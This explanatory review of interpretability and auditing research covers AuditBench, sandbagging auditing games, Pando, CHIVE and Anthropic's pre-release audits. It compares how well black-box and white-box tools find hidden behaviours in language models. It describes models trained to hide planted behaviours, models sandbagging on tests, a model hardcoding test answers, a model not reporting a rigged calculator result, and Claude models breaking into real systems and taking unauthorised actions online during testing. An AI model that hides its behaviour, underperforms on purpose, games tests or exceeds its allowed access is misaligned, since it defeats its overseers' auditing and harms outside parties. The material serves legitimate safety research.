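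The results also depended on which training data the agents could search. Agents with the complete data did better when they also had the natural language autoencoder. Agents with only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost at once. The natural language autoencoder did not help them, and they outperformed agents with the complete data, who tended to search the later training stages instead. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

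The test probably overstates how well natural language autoencoders work, because the researchers trained theirs on a layer where earlier work had already located a reward-model feature. Text from versions trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not reward models. An auditor without that knowledge would have to guess the layer or train several versions, and training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

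Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model being studied has detected that it is being tested. Researchers train them on examples with known answers. Investigators can ask about a specific suspicion, but the question may also prompt the oracle to make up a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10% in either direction. A natural language autoencoder isn't given a question, so the wording of a question can't influence its output.

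### AuditBench

All of these comparisons use one planted objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 test models with 14 planted behaviours, most of them unrelated to reward models. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted the behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to admit to it, using either a milder or a stronger method.

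The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model and write that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language-model judge decided that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration. Because every agent could chat, the difference in success between an agent with a tool and one with chat alone directly measures how much the tool helped.

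With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box:

- Text completion, in which the test model continues text outside the chat format, raised the rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the test model writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling raised it to 51.6%.

In each case, another language model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them all and returned the results. This automation accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat.

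The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. They helped on the easiest models, which had learned their hidden behaviours from documents and received the milder training against admitting them. On these models, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat alone and 46.9% on average with a white-box tool. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

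Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefills did best among the white-box tools, while SAEs and the logit lens added little. Steering the models towards honesty greatly reduced the overall success rate, to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Even on the easiest models, automated text completion reached 86.6%, far above the white-box average. That figure needs some caution, because these models had learned their behaviour from documents, and text completion has them produce similar text. How a test model was trained strongly affects which tools work on it. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and were then given the stronger training against admitting it. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and none, including the black-box tools, beat it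 by more than 2.1 points.

The black-box and white-box tools also didn't get quite the same help. An agent could give an automated black-box tool a hint, and the tool would write new inputs to match. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from the same 50 general prompts every time. One planted behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which may leave little trace in a model's activations when the prompt doesn't mention Anthropic. A fairer test might read activations while the model processes the tailored inputs, but none of the 13 configurations did this. However, the researchers put considerable work into filtering the white-box output so that an agent could use it.

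### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A tool's output can contain information about a hidden behaviour without helping the investigator to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They separately tested whether each tool's output contained such information, and found that tools that did well on this simpler test often didn't do well in full investigations.

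Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use unautomated text completion, it never did. At other times it had useful evidence but missed its significance. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on, and the agent read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for flattery.

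SAEs made a large difference in one case. On an easy version of a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 when it also had SAEs. Features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either automated prefilling or text completion. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, but with automated user sampling the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two versions. The model repeatedly wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour.

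A tool that lowers the agent's overall success rate might still be useful for finding particular behaviours. Petri, an automated system that holds many test conversations with a model, lowered the overall rate to 30.9%. But with Petri, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. *AuditBench* gave the agent only one extra tool at a time, so we don't know how much a good combination of tools would find.

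Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and much stronger ones are now available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of automation may matter less as agents improve. A better investigator might make better use of an SAE's clues, but it would probably also write better prompts, so it isn't obvious which kind of tool would benefit more.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Black-box methods did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those two. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified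 one of the five models correctly and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two right, which is fewer than the average of 2.5 they would get by tossing a coin for each model.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports very little success with black-box methods. Probes were more promising and correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but they also flagged harmless models. Further training was the most effective method, and a single correct worked answer from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. However, the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying the models that did it.

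It makes sense that black-box methods would work less well here than on *AuditBench*. An investigator who has the right conversation with a model can see it flatter people, but can't tell from a wrong test answer whether the model could have given the right one. The evidence comes from one team that examined five models and tried SAEs only after learning the answers. Probes did better than prompting but worse than the fine-tuning baseline.

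Fine-tuning may also help detect other hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a small share of a model's adjustable numbers on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the hidden behaviour will learn it faster. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but not the same. It also worked on a separate set of models the researchers built, where ten prompting attacks had failed.

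The researchers chose those seven models partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly, and didn't compare the method with baselines in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before writing the training examples. The method therefore seems better suited to checking a hypothesis than to forming one, which the *AuditBench* agent often struggled to do.

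## Whether the gains come from model internals and carry over to natural failures

When an agent with a white-box tool finds a planted behaviour that a chat-only agent misses, the tool may have revealed something no conversation could, or the chat-only agent may have asked the wrong questions. The most successful tools on *AuditBench* were automated ways of prompting, so plain chat was a weak baseline. Even a real advantage from using model internals might not carry over to natural faults, because training a model on one narrow behaviour could leave traces that ordinary training doesn't.

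### Models that explain themselves and models that don't

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how much a model would reveal when prompted. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy learned its own hidden rule, which used between one and four of the ten. A third of the copies also learned to give a true explanation after each decision, a third learned to give a confident explanation that named the wrong information, and the rest learned only to decide.

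A predictor then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from the ten examples, and GPT-4.1 applied it. In most versions of the test, the predictor also received one extra source of information about the same ten cases. The black-box source was prefilling, which starts the model's answer with its decision and the word "because" and lets the model continue. The white-box sources included gradient attribution, relevance patching and circuit tracing. Gradient attribution measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in each part of the input, and relevance patching is a refined version of it. Circuit tracing tries to map how features inside the model influence one another as it produces an answer.

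| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models' explanations of their own behavior were true, prefilling matched or beat every white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. The advantage was larger when examples were scarce, with relevance patching adding about 10 points when there were only three decisions to learn from.

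Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Call the observed decisions *D*, the model's explanation *V*, a new case *X*, the model's decision on it *Y*, and the tool's output *W*. The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) is the amount that *W* reveals about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already reveal. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

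To improve a guess, a tool has to shift the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the amount of new information it provides, *I*, limits how far they can shift. A gain of 5 percentage points requires 0.05 ≤ √(*I*/2), so *I* must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (a unit of information). This is small compared with the result of a fair coin toss, which contains about 0.69 nats. But a tool that only repeats what prompting has already revealed provides no new information, so it can't help an ideal predictor.

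Real predictors aren't ideal, so a tool can also improve their predictions just by helping them use the information they already have. *Pando* checks this with a simple program that looked for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. The program didn't use model internals, yet on the models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. However, it knew what kind of rule to look for, which an auditor usually wouldn't.

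To find out why most of the white-box tools failed, the researchers analysed what explained the differences between the importance scores each tool gave to pieces of information. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation came from whether the hidden rule used the information. For the logit lens, only 2% did, while 47% came from which piece of information was being scored. The logit lens could show that the model was representing a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision. SAE features chosen by gradient avoided this bias towards particular pieces of information but still carried almost no information about the rule. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the predictor, and gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching.

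### How training changes the result

Some of *Pando*'s negative results may come from damage to the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of these models in *How to Train Your Model Organism* and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. A language model could also easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. In one example, a model prompted for an explanation produced none, which handicaps black-box methods too. Retraining all 80 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most.

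Tools can also look better than they should. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. So if a tool found the quirk more easily in one model than another, the difference was unlikely to come from how often the model showed it.

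Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. They averaged only 10.8% on models trained with the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. The researchers also trained 96 more models on the outputs of models with quirks. The average was 16.3% for those that learned from one of the 61 models, and it fell to 5.6% when that model had received DPO.

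No simple training method makes a test model realistic. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended, substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Training methods that made one quirk hard to find often didn't do the same for another quirk or another base model. The strongest results also generally required comparing the model with a version from before it had the quirk, and a developer looking for a natural fault may not have a version without it.

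The study makes a single benchmark score hard to interpret, since the same tool can look useful or nearly useless on the same quirk depending on the model's training. It doesn't show that black-box methods would do better on the harder models. The researchers had checked that an investigator could learn almost nothing about the quirks from the models' answers to unrelated prompts.

Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so realism doesn't always make a tool's job harder. They then built 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose medical answers were biased by a patient's gender, age or race. Three white-box tools helped an auditing agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. Without these tools, the agent's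 success correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, which fits *Pando*'s finding that prompting works well on models that explain themselves. These correlations don't show which features of training cause a tool to succeed.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided the problem by testing tools on natural behaviour. In one example, the function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B got this range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. It had apparently treated the first input as a maximum because of its name.

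Their system, CHIVE, finds and tests explanations like this automatically:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the explanation.

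The researchers turned these experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers left out cases in between.

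The table gives the AUC for 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B, with three different models as the predictor.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

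No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The tools also didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3 8B. Letting the predictor consult the tools more often and read more word positions didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus became better at recognising edits that made no difference but worse at recognising those that did. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, having copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, it had correctly identified where the name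 came from.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to spot because they often leave something unexpected in the activations. If a chatbot's activations represent reward-model errors while it discusses a recipe, that is an obvious lead. In the randomNum case, the cause is already visible in the prompt, and the predictor has to work out whether it matters. The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that changed and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. *Pando* found a similar weakness in tools that show what a model represents. Gradient attribution did best in *Pando*, but CHIVE didn't test it.

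A fair objection in defense of these tools is that the predictors could only read activations. The researchers excluded steering and other changes to a model's internals because these come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. But anyone with access to the model can skip the prediction and run the edited prompt. CHIVE's full investigations cost only about $1 to $2 each in Opus fees, so a developer who wanted to explain the randomNum mistake would have little reason to read activations.

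Karvonen and colleagues accept that the task isn't useful in itself, but see it as practice for harder questions that a prompt edit can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Failure on the practice task is a bad sign but not conclusive, because the behaviours had causes that researchers could isolate by changing the text, and a predictor that reads the text already does well on those. An activation tool might contribute more when the cause isn't in the text. It's also unclear how much higher than 0.81 any predictor could score without running the edit.

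### Real failures in Claude

The best evidence for using internals on natural failures comes from Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five of these conversations with natural language autoencoders and found that the model represented the language it would answer in well before writing in it. In one conversation, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

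The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched for such examples and found them. This is a plausible diagnosis of a real fault, but the case study stops there and doesn't show whether removing the examples fixed the problem.

The audit also did not have a separate team look for the cause without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues later gave two older Claude models a description of the language switching and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 listed the malformed data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. An investigator could therefore have thought of the explanation without reading activations. The autoencoder may have made the researchers more confident about which explanation to pursue, but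 nobody has measured how much time that saved.

The same audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Evidence from the autoencoder suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result, rather than that it was being deceptive. A second white-box method, which traces the influence of SAE features, supported this explanation. However, behavioural testing had already found the problem, and both older Claude models guessed the cause on their first try in every attempt. Here too, the case study does not offer a fix.

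The case for white-box tools is stronger for detecting unspoken awareness of being tested, since a transcript may contain no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They flagged a transcript if the autoencoder's description at any of 50 randomly chosen word positions referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. They also flagged two ordinary coding conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations.

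The researchers compared the tool with reading the model's text. The tool usually found more awareness of being tested, except in a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, where the text revealed awareness more often. They argued against asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because it might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. They did not compare this method with the tool.

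This diagnosis can help repair a test, even if it doesn't repair the model. In the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, steering against test awareness brought back hidden misbehaviour, and Nanda stresses that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a black-box repair on Opus 4.6, rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. Measured test awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be chance. They measured only awareness, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting would uncover as much misbehaviour as steering.

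Anthropic investigated more serious failures in its 2026 security incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached outside systems, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

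That assessment combined black-box and white-box methods. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts, tested the models outside the original situations and analysed their activations. This is a sensible way to investigate an incident, but it doesn't show what the activation analysis added to the reruns. The internet connection also had an obvious fix that required no knowledge of the model's internals. None of this evidence links the activation analysis to a change that made the models safer.

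In a related case, black-box experiments gave evidence about why a model misbehaved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. This is evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it thought nobody real would be affected. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour doesn't establish that Anthropic had fixed the fault.
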